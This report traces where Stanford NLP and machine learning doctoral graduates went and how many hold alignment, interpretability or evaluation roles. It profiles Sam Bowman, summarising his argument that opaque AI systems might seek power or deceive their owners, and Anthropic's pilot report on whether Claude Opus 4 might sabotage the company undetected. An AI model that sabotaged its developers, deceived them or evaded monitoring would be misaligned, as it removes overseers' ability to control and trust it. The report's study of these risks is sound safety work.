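# Where Stanford's NLP and machine learning doctorates went: alignment, interpretability, evaluation or capabilities work

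## Who counts as a Stanford graduate, and what counts as safety work?

Stanford has trained doctoral students in natural language processing (NLP) since Christopher Manning joined its faculty in 1999. NLP is the part of computer science that deals with human language, including translation, question answering and extracting facts from text. The field changed when large language models, programs that learn to predict text by training on very large amounts of it, became good enough to serve as general assistants. A handful of companies build the most capable of these models, and they recruit people who studied them at universities like Stanford.

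Many researchers at those companies try to make the next model more capable or cheaper to run. Others work on safety. They try to make a model behave as its developers intend, look inside it to find out how it reaches its answers, or test it for dangerous abilities. The number of Stanford graduates who went into safety work depends heavily on who counts as a graduate and which jobs count as safety work.

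### The groups

Manning came to Stanford in autumn 1999 to fill a new joint post in linguistics and computer science. Nobody is sure exactly when the name "Stanford NLP Group" came into use, but according to the group's own account it certainly existed in 2000, and the Internet Archive has a copy of its website from that October. Dan Jurafsky joined in 2004 and Percy Liang in 2012. By 2025 the core faculty also included Christopher Potts, Tatsunori Hashimoto, Monica Lam, Diyi Yang and Yejin Choi. The group has no precise membership figures, but it estimates that it had fewer than ten members in its earliest years, a number in the teens until about 2010, and more than 100 now, counting students, postdoctoral researchers and staff.

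The Stanford NLP Group's research changed as the group grew. Until about 2020, its members mostly worked on particular language problems such as machine translation and question answering. Since 2021, according to the group's own summary, they have worked on large general models, with topics including benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), methods for turning a raw model into an assistant, causal analysis of what happens inside models, and ways to improve their safety. A student from this period could plausibly take a job in either safety or capabilities.

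Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) dates from August 2021. A foundation model learns from broad data at large scale, so that people can adapt it to many different tasks. *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021), the announcement from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, put the initial membership at more than 175 researchers from over ten departments, with Liang as director. The founders objected that industry held almost all the expertise and computing power for training such models, and they set out to build open tools for training and evaluating them. CRFM's research subjects now include interpretability and evaluation, along with data, architectures and training. Researchers join CRFM from their own departments, which run the doctoral programmes, so membership is weak evidence of who trained whom.

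The statistical learning group, now called the Stanford Machine Learning Group, is harder to date. It brings together faculty, students and postdocs from AI, computer systems, theory and statistics. Its older name still appears in Stanford Data Science's *Christopher Re*, a faculty profile that places the computer scientist Christopher Ré in the "Statistical Machine Learning Group". Neither the profile nor the group's page has a founding date.

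Three adjoining labs also matter here, because their students work on closely related problems and often share advisers with the larger groups:

- IRIS, short for Intelligence through Robotic Interaction at Scale, is Chelsea Finn's lab. Finn has been on the Stanford faculty since 2019. The Stanford IRIS Lab works on robotics and machine learning, and has ties to both the Machine Learning Group and CRFM.
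- Hazy Research is Ré's lab, and works on machine learning and the computer systems that run it. The oldest post on the Hazy Research site is from March 2017. On his Stanford University page Ré writes that the lab's "real goal" is to help students become professors, entrepreneurs and researchers.
- CoCoLab, the Computation and Cognition Lab, belongs to Noah Goodman, who came to Stanford's psychology department in 2010 and has held a joint post in psychology and computer science since 2017, according to Goodman, in *Curriculum Vitae of Noah D. Goodman*. CoCoLab studies language and reasoning in people and in machines.

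### What a Stanford doctorate involves

The standard length of the computer science doctorate is six years. According to Stanford University's official programme entry, *Doctor of Philosophy*, new students spend their first year working with one to three professors in turn and should choose a permanent adviser by the end of it. They should apply for candidacy by the end of the second year and pass a qualifying exam in their area by the end of the third. In the fourth year they present a thesis proposal. The dissertation is the most important requirement, and its oral defence consists of a public talk of about an hour followed by private questioning.

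A student whose adviser is outside computer science must also have a co-adviser in it, which is one reason two professors often share a student. The adviser and at least two other readers form a reading committee. Its members supervise the research and sign the final draft, according to Stanford University's *PhD* page on such committees. A published Stanford dissertation is therefore good evidence that its author finished the doctorate.

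Postdoctoral researchers, or postdocs, already have a doctorate, usually from another university, and come to Stanford for a few years of further research. Students who leave before submitting a dissertation have no doctorate, however many papers they wrote at Stanford. The NLP Group's history mentions an early student who dropped out.

This report includes people who completed a Stanford doctorate in 2016 or later, in any department, if their adviser or co-adviser was a professor in the NLP Group or the Machine Learning Group, or was Finn, Ré or Goodman. Other members of the reading committee don't count as advisers. *Christopher Manning and Ph.D. Students’ Dissertations* gives the month and department of every dissertation Manning has supervised. Seventeen fall between June 2016 and June 2025: twelve in computer science, three in linguistics, one in biomedical informatics, and one in management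 science and engineering. Limiting the report to computer science would therefore exclude five of them. The 2016 cutoff is arbitrary, and it excludes Angel Chang's dissertation of December 2015 but includes Gabor Angeli's of June 2016.

Linguists are a larger share elsewhere. *Christopher Potts +> Group* lists twelve people whose doctorates Potts has supervised as primary adviser since 2016, nine of them in linguistics. Linguistics graduates often stay in universities. Of the eight linguistics doctorates since 2016 on Jurafsky's alumni page, Stanford University's *dan's lab (and see the stanford nlp group)*, five now hold faculty posts. Counting linguists therefore lowers any percentage of "Stanford graduates at AI companies". This report counts them because they had the same advisers and many of them worked on the same models.

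The rule also excludes some people whom readers might consider Stanford researchers. Esin Durmus was a postdoc with Jurafsky and Hashimoto from 2020 to 2022 and is now a research scientist at Anthropic, but she did not do her doctorate under them. The Stanford IRIS Lab's *Lab Members* page lists a former master's student who went to OpenAI. Counting such people would be reasonable in a study of Stanford's overall influence, but it would make a study of doctoral training less clear, since two years as a postdoc are different from six years as a student.

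Adding up the advisers' lists would not give an accurate total, because some graduates appear on more than one. Manning and Potts both list Sam Bowman, whom they advised jointly. Eric Mitchell appears with Manning's students and with Finn's. Potts and Jurafsky share a 2020 graduate whose name they write differently. The lists can also be out of date. Potts already includes Zhengxuan Wu, who graduated in 2026 with Manning as co-chair, but Manning's own list stops in June 2025. Some entries are also incomplete. Jurafsky's list has a few with no degree or no year, and Finn's lab groups its alumni under "PhD students" without graduation dates, so confirming that someone finished requires a dissertation or the graduate's own page.

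On the standard six-year schedule, a student who arrived in autumn 2021, just after CRFM opened, would finish in 2027. People who have spent their whole doctorate in the foundation model period are only now starting to graduate, and most of those in the count began their studies before it.

### Kinds of job

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, namely OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. This report separately treats Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2025. Some safety jobs are outside frontier labs, such as studying the inside of models at a nonprofit, and most people at frontier labs don't have safety jobs.

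Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by what happens inside it, for instance by finding which internal signals lead to a particular answer. Evaluation measures what a model can do or how it behaves, and the results may inform safety decisions or product development. Capabilities work is mainly meant to make models more able, faster or more useful.

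Some jobs, such as those in post-training, don't fit neatly into any of these categories. In post-training, developers shape a model that has already learned to predict text into an assistant. One method is preference training, which uses judgements of which of two answers is better to push the model towards the preferred kind. This can make an assistant more honest and more pleasant to use, and researchers disagree about whether to call it alignment.

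A safety role is a job on an alignment or interpretability team, or in evaluation meant to find dangers. A mixed role is a job in preference training, general evaluation or research on AI's effects on society. The narrow count includes only safety roles, and the wide count adds mixed roles. The narrow count suits readers who believe preference training is mostly product work. Readers who regard it as the most successful alignment method so far will find the wide count more accurate, though it also includes some people whose daily work has little to do with safety.

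This report classifies graduates by their jobs rather than their dissertations. A graduate who wrote a thesis on interpretability and then took a job speeding up model training is doing capabilities work and appears in neither count.

### Three cases

A graduate who joins the interpretability team at a frontier lab and names the team on a personal page has a safety role and is included in both counts. This applies even if the team's findings also help the company build better models, because the definition classifies roles by team, not by every use of the team's results.

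A graduate who builds benchmarks that a lab uses to decide whether a new model is good enough to release as a product has a mixed role and appears only in the wide count. If the same person moved to a team that tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks, the job would become a safety role, though the daily work of writing test questions, running models on them and checking the scores might hardly change. The two roles differ in the purpose of the measurement, which outsiders can't always see, so a graduate whose job description mentions only "evaluation" stays in the mixed group.

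The hardest graduates to place are those whose only published job title is "member of technical staff", because it doesn't show which team they joined. In July 2025, Anthropic gave this one title to everyone it hired for research or engineering, according to its careers page, *Join the team*. The November 2026 version, *Shape how AI meets the world*, no longer includes that statement, but it still tells applicants that the company's engineers do a lot of research and its researchers a lot of engineering. Anthropic still uses the title, which can apply to a former executive as well as a new graduate. In March 2026 it hired the chief technology officer of the software company Workday as a member of technical staff, according to *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role*, a Business Insider story reposted by 1001rss.

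Other common job titles are hardly more informative. The Stanford IRIS Lab describes Rafael Rafailov as a member of technical staff at Thinking Machines and Mitchell as a research scientist at OpenAI. *Students and Postdoctoral Researchers*, the statistician John Duchi's list of his students, has "Researcher, OpenAI" for Yu Bai, who took a doctorate in statistics in 2019. CoCoLab's page lists only "Anthropic" for Jesse Mu. That page is also out of date in places. It still lists Elisa Kreiss as a current affiliate, although Potts dates her doctorate to 2023.

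Unless there is better evidence, a person with such a title counts as a frontier lab hire whose job is unknown, and goes into neither the narrow nor the wide count. Both counts are therefore too low if any of the unknown jobs are safety jobs, which seems likely. Guessing from the dissertation instead would tend to confirm whatever one already believed about the graduate's adviser.

A statement by the graduate, the adviser or the employer that names the team is better evidence. Papers can help too, but one safety paper doesn't show that someone was on a safety team. Anthropic tells applicants that all its papers have engineers among their authors, often as first author, so someone named on an interpretability paper may have built the software for it and then moved to another project. Several papers on the same subject over a few years are much stronger evidence.

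## How many graduates went to frontier labs, and how many joined safety teams?

Public records show 85 people who fit the definition of a Stanford graduate, and 13 of them have a frontier lab as their latest known employer. Only one has a job that is clearly a safety role, or two if mixed roles are counted. These safety figures are much less reliable than the frontier lab figure because the records don't name the teams of ten of the 13, or of three more people at other AI labs. The records also show no recent job for 27 graduates.

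### Sixty names from four lists

The count starts with four alumni lists. Manning lists 17 dissertations, which confirm that the students finished, but no jobs. Stanford's *dan's lab*, the alumni page for Jurafsky's group, gives jobs for nearly everyone but mixes its 20 doctorates since 2016 with postdocs, master's students and visitors. The count excludes Lily Clifford, who appears on that page with a department and an employer but no degree. Potts, in *Group*, names 12 graduates and their co-advisers but no employers. The Stanford IRIS Lab lists 14 doctoral alumni with jobs but no years, though none can have finished before Finn arrived in 2019.

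The four lists have 63 entries but 60 people, because Bowman, Mitchell and Ignacio Cases are each on two lists. The table below lists Bowman and Mitchell only under Manning and Cases only under Jurafsky, which leaves Potts with 10 graduates and Finn with 13.

Some of the 60 may have doctorates from other universities. The IRIS Lab's website doesn't list the university that awarded each degree. It lists visiting doctoral students separately, which suggests that the rest were Stanford students, but that is weak evidence. All 14 stay in the count for now, though a check against dissertation records could remove one or two.

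### Where the sixty went

Jurafsky's graduates are the easiest to trace, since the page lists jobs for 18 of the 20. Only Urvashi Khandelwal, who graduated in 2021, is at a frontier lab, as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Ten work at universities. Seven work at other companies, including a hedge fund and several startups, and two of those seven also have university posts. The page lists no job for Ria Kalluri or Yiwei Luo.

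Five of Finn's 13 graduates with known jobs went to frontier labs, compared with one of 18 for Jurafsky. Annie Xie, Allan Zhou and Archit Sharma are at Google DeepMind, Mitchell is at OpenAI, and Tianhe Yu's entry lists only "Google". The count includes Yu on the assumption that a Google research scientist from a machine learning lab probably works with DeepMind. Rafailov is at Thinking Machines, and the other seven went to Tesla, Waymo, the Toyota Research Institute and various smaller companies. Zipeng Fu has no job listed.

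Manning's graduates have to be traced one at a time. The Stanford NLP Group's *In Their Own Words* (2016) has short farewell notes by the earliest four. Angeli was starting Eloquent Labs, a customer service software company, and Bowman was going to New York University as an assistant professor. Thang Luong was joining Google Brain, a research team that Google merged into Google DeepMind in 2023. Natalia Silveira was joining a research team at Apple.

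Those notes are now ten years old, so the count uses them only as evidence of first jobs and treats the latest jobs of all four as unknown. Bowman's academic job, for example, began in 2016, which isn't enough to classify him as an academic today. The next section covers his later career.

Five of Manning's later graduates have more recent jobs on record:

- Sida Wang (2017) is a research scientist at Meta. Facebook AI's *Sida Wang* names Liang as a second adviser.
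- Danqi Chen (2018) runs a research group at Princeton, where Chen, in *Danqi Chen*, lists former students going back to 2020.
- Ashwin Paranjape (2022) is founding AI lead at Samaya AI, a startup.
- Mitchell (2024) is the OpenAI researcher on the IRIS Lab's list.
- Anna Goldie (2025) founded Ricursive Intelligence, a company that applies AI to chip design, after working at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

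The remaining eight are Tim Dozat, Peng Qi, Yuhao Zhang, Kevin Clark, Abigail See, Jenny Hong, John Hewitt and Shikhar Murty. Their adviser's list doesn't give their jobs, but several probably have public careers that their own pages would show.

Potts's ten remaining graduates also have no jobs listed. Seven took their doctorates in linguistics and three in computer science. The most recent, Zhengxuan Wu, graduated in 2026 and is unlikely to have had more than one job since.

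### Statistics and engineering

Duchi's list is the best available record for the statistical learning side. Duchi names 14 people who have finished doctorates since 2019: six in electrical engineering, five in statistics, two in computer science, and one in management science and engineering. A count limited to computer science would have missed Yu Bai, a statistician now at OpenAI, and Karan Chadha, an electrical engineer who is now a research scientist at Meta. Annie Marsden, one of the two computer scientists, is at Google DeepMind.

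Eight others are at universities or at companies such as Apple, Amazon and Waymo, and Gary Cheng has no job listed.

The remaining two are harder to classify. Daniel Levy is a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, a company set up in 2024 to build a safe AI system far more capable than people. Yair Carmon is a researcher there and an assistant professor at Tel Aviv University. The company isn't one of the five frontier labs as defined here, so neither is a frontier lab hire. Working there isn't enough to count them as safety researchers, because OpenAI and Anthropic also describe safety as part of their mission and most of their staff don't have safety roles. Duchi's list doesn't include what either person works on, so both are among those at an AI lab whose team is unknown. Counting the whole company as a safety team would raise the narrow count from one to three.

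### Goodman, Ré, Liang, Ma and Hashimoto

The other advisers have left only partial records, which produce 11 more names.

CoCoLab lists 13 former graduate students with their departments but no graduation years, and some certainly finished before 2016. Goodman has held a post in computer science only since 2017, so the three computer science students probably finished after that. They are Jesse Mu, who is at Anthropic, Alex Tamkin, an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, and Mike Wu, who went to a finance startup. The count includes only these three, and most of the other ten were psychologists.

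Ré's lab, Hazy Research, published an alumni page in December 2024 that lists 31 people without separating doctoral students from postdocs. Kush Bhatia, for instance, is at Google DeepMind, but he was a postdoc. The count includes only the five people the page describes as having graduated from the lab. Four of them co-founded companies or went to a government research institute. The fifth, Khaled Saab, went to Google DeepMind to work on medical uses of its models and has since moved to OpenAI.

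This strict test surely excludes some people with Stanford doctorates. The most important is Braden Hancock, who in 2024 became a director of AI at Meta, in charge of the central group that evaluates its generative models. That is a mixed role, so confirming Hancock's doctorate would add one to the wide count. But including all 31 names would probably lower the share at frontier labs, because only three of them were at one in December 2024. Most of the 31 are professors or company founders.

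Liang's students are the largest gap. His Stanford profile, which includes courses for 2025–26, names current doctoral students but no graduates. His page in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a volunteer database of who supervised whom, lists two students: Jacob Steinhardt (2018) and Daniel Selsam (2019). That list is incomplete, because it omits Wang, whose 2017 doctorate Liang co-advised.

Steinhardt is now an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and runs Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds tools for understanding the most capable AI systems. Running Transluce is the only job in the count that qualifies as a safety role under the definition used here. Selsam's database entry lists no job.

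*Tengyu Ma*, a Stanford faculty profile from 2023–24, lists four doctoral students whose dissertations Ma was supervising or co-supervising. One of them, Sang Michael Xie, has since finished his doctorate and joined OpenAI, where he works on training data. The other three were still students according to the profile, so the count excludes them.

Hashimoto adds nobody to the count. He was a postdoc with Duchi until 2019, so a student who started with him in 2020 would finish in 2026 on the six-year schedule.

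### The count

Each person appears once in the table. The column for unknown teams includes people at Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence as well as the five frontier labs.

| Adviser | Graduates | At frontier labs | Narrow count | Wide count | At an AI lab, team unknown | No recent job known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manning | 17 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Jurafsky | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
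| Potts | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Finn | 13 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Duchi | 14 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Goodman, Ré, Liang and Ma (partial) | 11 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 85 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 13 | 27 |

The 13 people at frontier labs are 15% of the total, or 22% of the 58 whose recent jobs are known. Excluding the partial records lowers the 15% only slightly, to 14% (10 of 74).

Six of the 13 are at Google or Google DeepMind, four at OpenAI, two at Meta, one at Anthropic and none at xAI. The Anthropic figure is especially uncertain, since one Anthropic job missing from the advisers' lists would double it.

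Only three of the 13 have jobs that the records describe well enough to classify. Going by those descriptions, Saab and Xie do capabilities work. Wang is a borderline case. Wang's personal page, which has papers up to 2025, lists about 15 recent projects on models that write code, six of them benchmarks. One of the papers is about random error in language model test scores. This is general evaluation with no obvious connection to finding dangers, so Wang is in the wide count. Someone who thinks the benchmarks mainly serve to improve coding models could reasonably exclude Wang, which would make the wide count one as well.

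Neither count includes university posts, because a professor's title doesn't identify a team or the purpose of the research. This matters most for Rishi Bommasani, who graduated in 2025 and is now a senior research scholar at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. On the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's page of graduates looking for jobs, Bommasani described the research as building "the foundations for AI policy". Counting that as research on AI's effects on society would raise the wide count to three.

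Dissertation research doesn't reliably predict a graduate's job. On SAIL's page, Kyle Hsu, one of Finn's graduates, described a research focus on learning representations "for interpretability and safety", but the IRIS Lab now lists Hsu as a research scientist at Tesla.

### First jobs and latest jobs

The table uses each graduate's latest recorded job. First jobs would give a different result, but few are known because most advisers overwrite the old employer when they update a page.

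For ten of the 85 graduates, the records list a first job separately from later ones, leaving aside those whose next post had not yet started when their adviser wrote the entry. Four of the ten began at a frontier lab. Luong joined Google Brain, Saab joined Google DeepMind, and Xie was a research scientist at Meta before moving to OpenAI. Steinhardt spent a year as a postdoc split between OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and is now outside the frontier labs. The other six, including Angeli, Bowman and Silveira, began elsewhere. Wang was an instructor at Princeton and the Institute for Advanced Study before going to Meta. Aman Sinha, one of Duchi's graduates, founded Trustworthy AI, a company, and is now at Waymo. Rob Voigt, one of Jurafsky's, was a postdoc before becoming an assistant professor at Northwestern.

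People move in both directions, and ten is too small a number to show which direction is more common. Goldie had worked at two frontier labs but now runs a company that isn't one, so she is counted in the table as outside the frontier labs. Including everyone who had ever worked at one would add Goldie, Luong and Steinhardt, bringing the total to at least 16.

First jobs are better for judging what Stanford prepares people to do, because the adviser's influence is strongest then, while latest jobs are better for judging where graduates are having an effect now. The table has to compare a 2016 graduate's latest job with a 2025 graduate's first one, which mixes the two questions. It also mixes two job markets, because a new graduate in 2016 had far fewer chances of working at a frontier lab. Anthropic and Thinking Machines didn't exist then, and OpenAI had only just started.

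### If every unknown is a safety role, or none is

Of the 40 unknowns in the table, 13 are people at AI labs on unnamed teams, who could easily be in safety roles. The other 27 have no recent job on record.

| Assumption | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|
| No unknown is a safety role | 1 (1%) | 2 (2%) |
| Everyone on an unnamed lab team has a safety role | 14 (16%) | 15 (18%) |
| Every unknown has a safety role | 41 (48%) | 42 (49%) |

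The last row is only a limit, since it would require all ten of Potts's untraced graduates, seven of them linguists, to be working on AI safety. The middle row is also very unlikely, since it would mean that none of these 13 people works on making models more capable. Even so, it is useful as a ceiling on how many people doing safety work the lists could have missed among those already known to be at labs.

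The first row is certainly too low. It would be right only if none of the 40 people, many of them experts on language models, worked on alignment, interpretability or dangerous abilities. The true narrow count is probably closer to the first row than the second, but the lists aren't enough to confirm this.

The untraced graduates matter less for the frontier lab figure. If none of the 27 is at a frontier lab, the total stays at 13, or 15%. If all of them are, it reaches 40, or 47%. They include Manning's recent computer science graduates, who seem much more likely to have gone to a lab than Potts's linguists. If half of Manning's 12 untraced graduates and one or two of the others were at frontier labs, the share would be about 24%. That is a guess, but most of the uncertainty seems to come from Manning's list, and tracing those 12 people would remove much of it.

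### Sources of error

A recent update to one entry on an alumni page doesn't mean that the others are current. The page for Jurafsky's lab lists a postdoc whose stay ended in 2026, so somebody has edited it this year, but it still lists Isabel Papadimitriou as an incoming assistant professor starting in September 2025. The same page lists Martijn Bartelds both as a former postdoc now at the company Together AI and as a former visiting student who is "now postdoc at Stanford". Bartelds isn't in the count, but someone who is could also have conflicting entries. CoCoLab lists Justine Kao at Apple, while Stanford's page for Jurafsky lists her at Facebook AI, and neither entry has a date.

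The frontier lab figure is probably too low because some advisers' pages are out of date. People who graduated before about 2022 had few such labs to join, and some will have moved to one since without their adviser updating the page. But the figure also includes some people, such as Goldie, who have left to start companies.

Co-advising causes omissions as well as double counting, and omissions are harder to find, because each adviser may leave a shared student for the other to list. One research scientist at Meta took a Stanford doctorate under Liang, Manning and the computer scientist Jure Leskovec, but is missing from Manning's list. Since Liang's profile has no public list of graduates, that person isn't in the table. SAIL's page lists Liang and the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh as Siddharth Karamcheti's advisers, so he could be omitted in the same way. Rohith Kuditipudi, a current student,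 is on both Duchi's list and Liang's profile, and will need to be counted only once.

Alumni pages don't record moves between teams. If a researcher at OpenAI moved from a product team to an alignment team, or the reverse, the adviser's page would still list them as "Research Scientist at OpenAI". This affects the safety counts far more than the frontier lab count, which changes only when someone changes employer. A safety count is therefore reliable only as of the date of its evidence, even when the people counted have had the same employer for years.

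Some pages are also more likely to include people who have done well. Hazy Research wrote its list to celebrate its alumni's achievements, and asked former members to email if they wanted to be added or to change their details. People with a new company or a professorship have more reason to write in than someone with an ordinary engineering job. This is one reason to keep the partial records in a separate row.

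The missing pages are the most serious problem. Liang has been on the faculty since 2012, long enough to have had as many graduates as Manning or Jurafsky. If he has had between 15 and 20 since 2016, and about five are already in the table under him or another adviser, 10 to 15 people are missing. Liang directs CRFM, and these graduates worked on the subjects that frontier labs recruit for. The graduates of Monica Lam, Diyi Yang and Yejin Choi are missing too. SAIL's page includes one of Lam's students, Sina Semnani, who was looking for a job as a research scientist or machine learning engineer.

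These gaps mean the total of 85 is too low, and the share at frontier labs probably is too. If Liang's missing graduates went to frontier labs at the same rate as Finn's, about two in five, adding 15 of them would raise the overall share from 15% to 19%. The rate would have to be much higher for frontier labs to be the usual destination for these graduates.

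## Which graduates joined alignment teams?

Sam Bowman is the clearest case of a Stanford graduate on an alignment team, though the count so far lists his recent job as unknown because his advisers' lists don't give it. Jesse Mu probably belongs in the same group, but his own page doesn't name a team. Alex Tamkin has had a mixed role, studying AI's effects on society. Anna Goldie helped develop a well-known alignment method before leaving Anthropic to start a company. All four have worked at Anthropic.

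According to Anthropic's *Alignment*, the company's alignment team develops ways to train its Claude models to be helpful, honest and harmless. It also tests whether the models stay that way in a wide range of situations and studies the risks when they behave unexpectedly.

### Sam Bowman and the SNLI dataset

Bowman started at Stanford mainly as a phonologist, studying the sound systems of languages. Potts (2023, *Podcast episode*) interviewed him about his change of field. Richard Socher, another of Manning's students, spoke about neural networks that were beginning to do interesting things with language in a guest lecture for Potts's course, and Bowman moved into NLP.

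Bowman wanted to know how much these neural networks understood. He chose to test them with natural language inference, in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. No existing dataset had enough examples to train a neural network. The best, written by experts, had about a hundred, and a newer one had about 4,500 for training. In an advising meeting, either Manning or Potts remarked that Bowman could always build a dataset himself. Bowman didn't take the idea very seriously for a couple of months.

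Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. To build it, they recruited about 2,500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker read the caption of a photograph, without seeing the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of it, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true example and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one.

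In earlier collections, it was often unclear whether two sentences described the same event. If one sentence reports that a boat sank in the Pacific and another that a boat sank in the Atlantic, they contradict each other only if they are about the same boat, which the text doesn't settle. Having workers write about a single photographed scene mostly avoided this ambiguity. Bowman chose not to show them the photographs, in case they relied on details that a program reading only the text couldn't know.

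SNLI has 570,152 sentence pairs, with 550,152 for training, 10,000 for tuning programs during development and 10,000 for the final test. It was about a hundred times larger than any other collection of its type. To check its quality, the team asked four more people to label each of about 57,000 pairs, so that each had five labels, including the original writer's. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%.

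At first, the best neural network roughly tied with a simpler program that relied on which words the two sentences contained and got 78.2% of the test pairs right. By September 2016, the network in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016) had reached 88.0%. Individual labellers had agreed with the majority label 89.0% of the time, so the network was close to human performance by that measure. The human figure is slightly inflated because each person's own vote helped decide the majority.

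Bowman told Potts that nearly all the sentences in SNLI described everyday scenes, such as people playing with dogs on a beach, so a network could score well by memorising facts about such scenes. He also worried that researchers had begun to treat SNLI as a competition, and that some of their papers showed little beyond a higher score on this one dataset.

### From New York University to alignment

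Manning lists Bowman's July 2016 dissertation as *Modeling Natural Language Semantics in Learned Representations*. The title doesn't suggest an interest in safety, and SNLI was built to compare ways of representing meaning. Bowman then joined the faculty of New York University (NYU), where he continued to build tests.

The first was MultiNLI, which Bowman made with Adina Williams and others. It took sentences from ten kinds of source, including news articles and telephone calls, but supplied large amounts of training data from only five. A program that had learned only patterns specific to those five would do badly on the rest. To Bowman's surprise, most programs did about as well on the unfamiliar sources as on the familiar ones. He then worked on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks. Some early users left out one task as impossible, but better-trained versions of the same kind of program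 soon began to solve it.

Samuel Bowman publicly expressed concern about AI risk in 2021. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that NLP researchers were reacting to hype by making misleading claims about how little their systems could do. He objected to such claims partly because they would leave people unprepared for the potentially enormous effects of later advances, and he meant the paper partly as an introduction to AI risk for his own field. His profile on the site of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, is titled *Samuel Bowman* and includes an undated statement he wrote while an assistant professor. He thought it likely that people would keep putting AI systems to higher-stakes uses without conclusive evidence that they were reliable, which could lead to catastrophic accidents.

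Bowman gave the fullest account on NYU's website, where he announced a new Alignment Research Group. He wrote that AI systems had matched people on most of the benchmarks that researchers took seriously in 2018 or 2019, and that the speed of this progress had shocked him. He thought another decade or so of similar progress could plausibly produce systems with human-like reasoning and planning. If nobody could follow how such systems reached their decisions, he argued, they might seek power or deceive their owners while pursuing goals that had seemed harmless. He also said he had encountered some of these ideas through effective altruism, a movement about doing as much good as possible with one's money and work. His contact with it began with donations to charities unrelated to AI.

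On this evidence, Bowman's interest in safety began at NYU, several years after his doctorate. Stanford gave him experience in designing tests, which the new group's plans relied on. The group planned "sandwiching" experiments, in which researchers try to solve a task reliably with the help of an AI model that knows something they don't but often makes mistakes. Success would suggest ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Bowman also recommended Steinhardt's Berkeley lab, among other places, to readers who wanted jobs in the field. Steinhardt is the only graduate in the count so far with a confirmed safety role.

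Potts was sceptical about the word "alignment". Bowman explained that developers first teach an AI system how language and the world work, then communicate what they want from it, and that alignment is the second part. Potts answered that this was everyday practice throughout AI, and that the word didn't specify whose wishes a system should follow. Bowman accepted that many people disagreed about that, but said researchers could make progress on steering systems while others worked on who should steer them. His definition is much wider than the one for safety roles, since, as he pointed out, it would cover training a general language model to label sentence pairs like those in SNLI.

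### Bowman at Anthropic

Bowman went to Anthropic during a sabbatical and has been on extended leave from NYU since 2022. On his university page, he says he leads a research group at the company on the alignment and evaluation of language models. In the Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman*, he describes his work as technical AI safety. According to *Sam Bowman*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, his group also works on AI welfare, which asks whether AI systems have interests people should take into account.

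The MATS profile lists his job title only as "member of technical staff", but descriptions of his group show that his role is in safety. Counting him raises the number of graduates at frontier labs from 13 to 14, the narrow count from one to two, and the wide count from two to three.

The best public example of this work is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether Anthropic's own models might sabotage the company or its customers. It looks mainly at Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when the writing began. The report was practice for the formal argument that the company's safety policy will require once a model passes a certain level of ability, which Opus 4 hadn't reached.

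The report concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of the model acting on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. It expressed moderate confidence both that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that the model couldn't reliably carry out complicated sabotage without detection. It judged this insufficient by itself, so it also examined the most likely routes to disaster individually.

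The reviews are important because a company has an interest in finding its own product safe. An internal team and METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, both saw evidence that Anthropic didn't publish. Both agreed with the assessment of overall risk but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. In response, Bowman's team substantially revised its account of the dangers, and Anthropic changed some of its training to make the models' reasoning easier to monitor.

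A month later, Bowman (2025) reported in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the analysis had taken six months, drawn on information from hundreds of people and covered nine routes to catastrophic harm in about 60 pages. He also said that current models could do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. Safety researchers had expected to base such a case on a model's lack of ability, its good intentions or the controls around it, but Bowman found that this framework didn't work well for the models Anthropic had.

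Anthropic has continued to publish the kind of assessment Bowman had led. In February, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 included a long alignment assessment, and its *Risk Report* (2026) opened its analysis with sabotage. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) followed in April for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. All three covers list the company but no authors, so they don't show whether Bowman worked on the documents, whereas the 2025 report is firm evidence of his role.

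### Jesse Mu

Mu finished a computer science doctorate in 2023, advised by Goodman. In *Jesse Mu*, Mu says the research was mainly about using language in machine learning, such as training models with written explanations or building agents that talk to one another. Some of it was close to safety research, such as *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), a paper with Jacob Andreas about interpreting neural networks. Other papers were more about efficiency, including one from 2023 on compressing the instructions people give a language model.

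During the doctorate, Mu held an AI fellowship from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later funded part of Bowman's group at NYU. Bowman wrote that the foundation was trying to help alignment research grow. The fellowship shows that Mu had some contact with people who cared about AI risk while at Stanford, but not that Mu shared their concerns.

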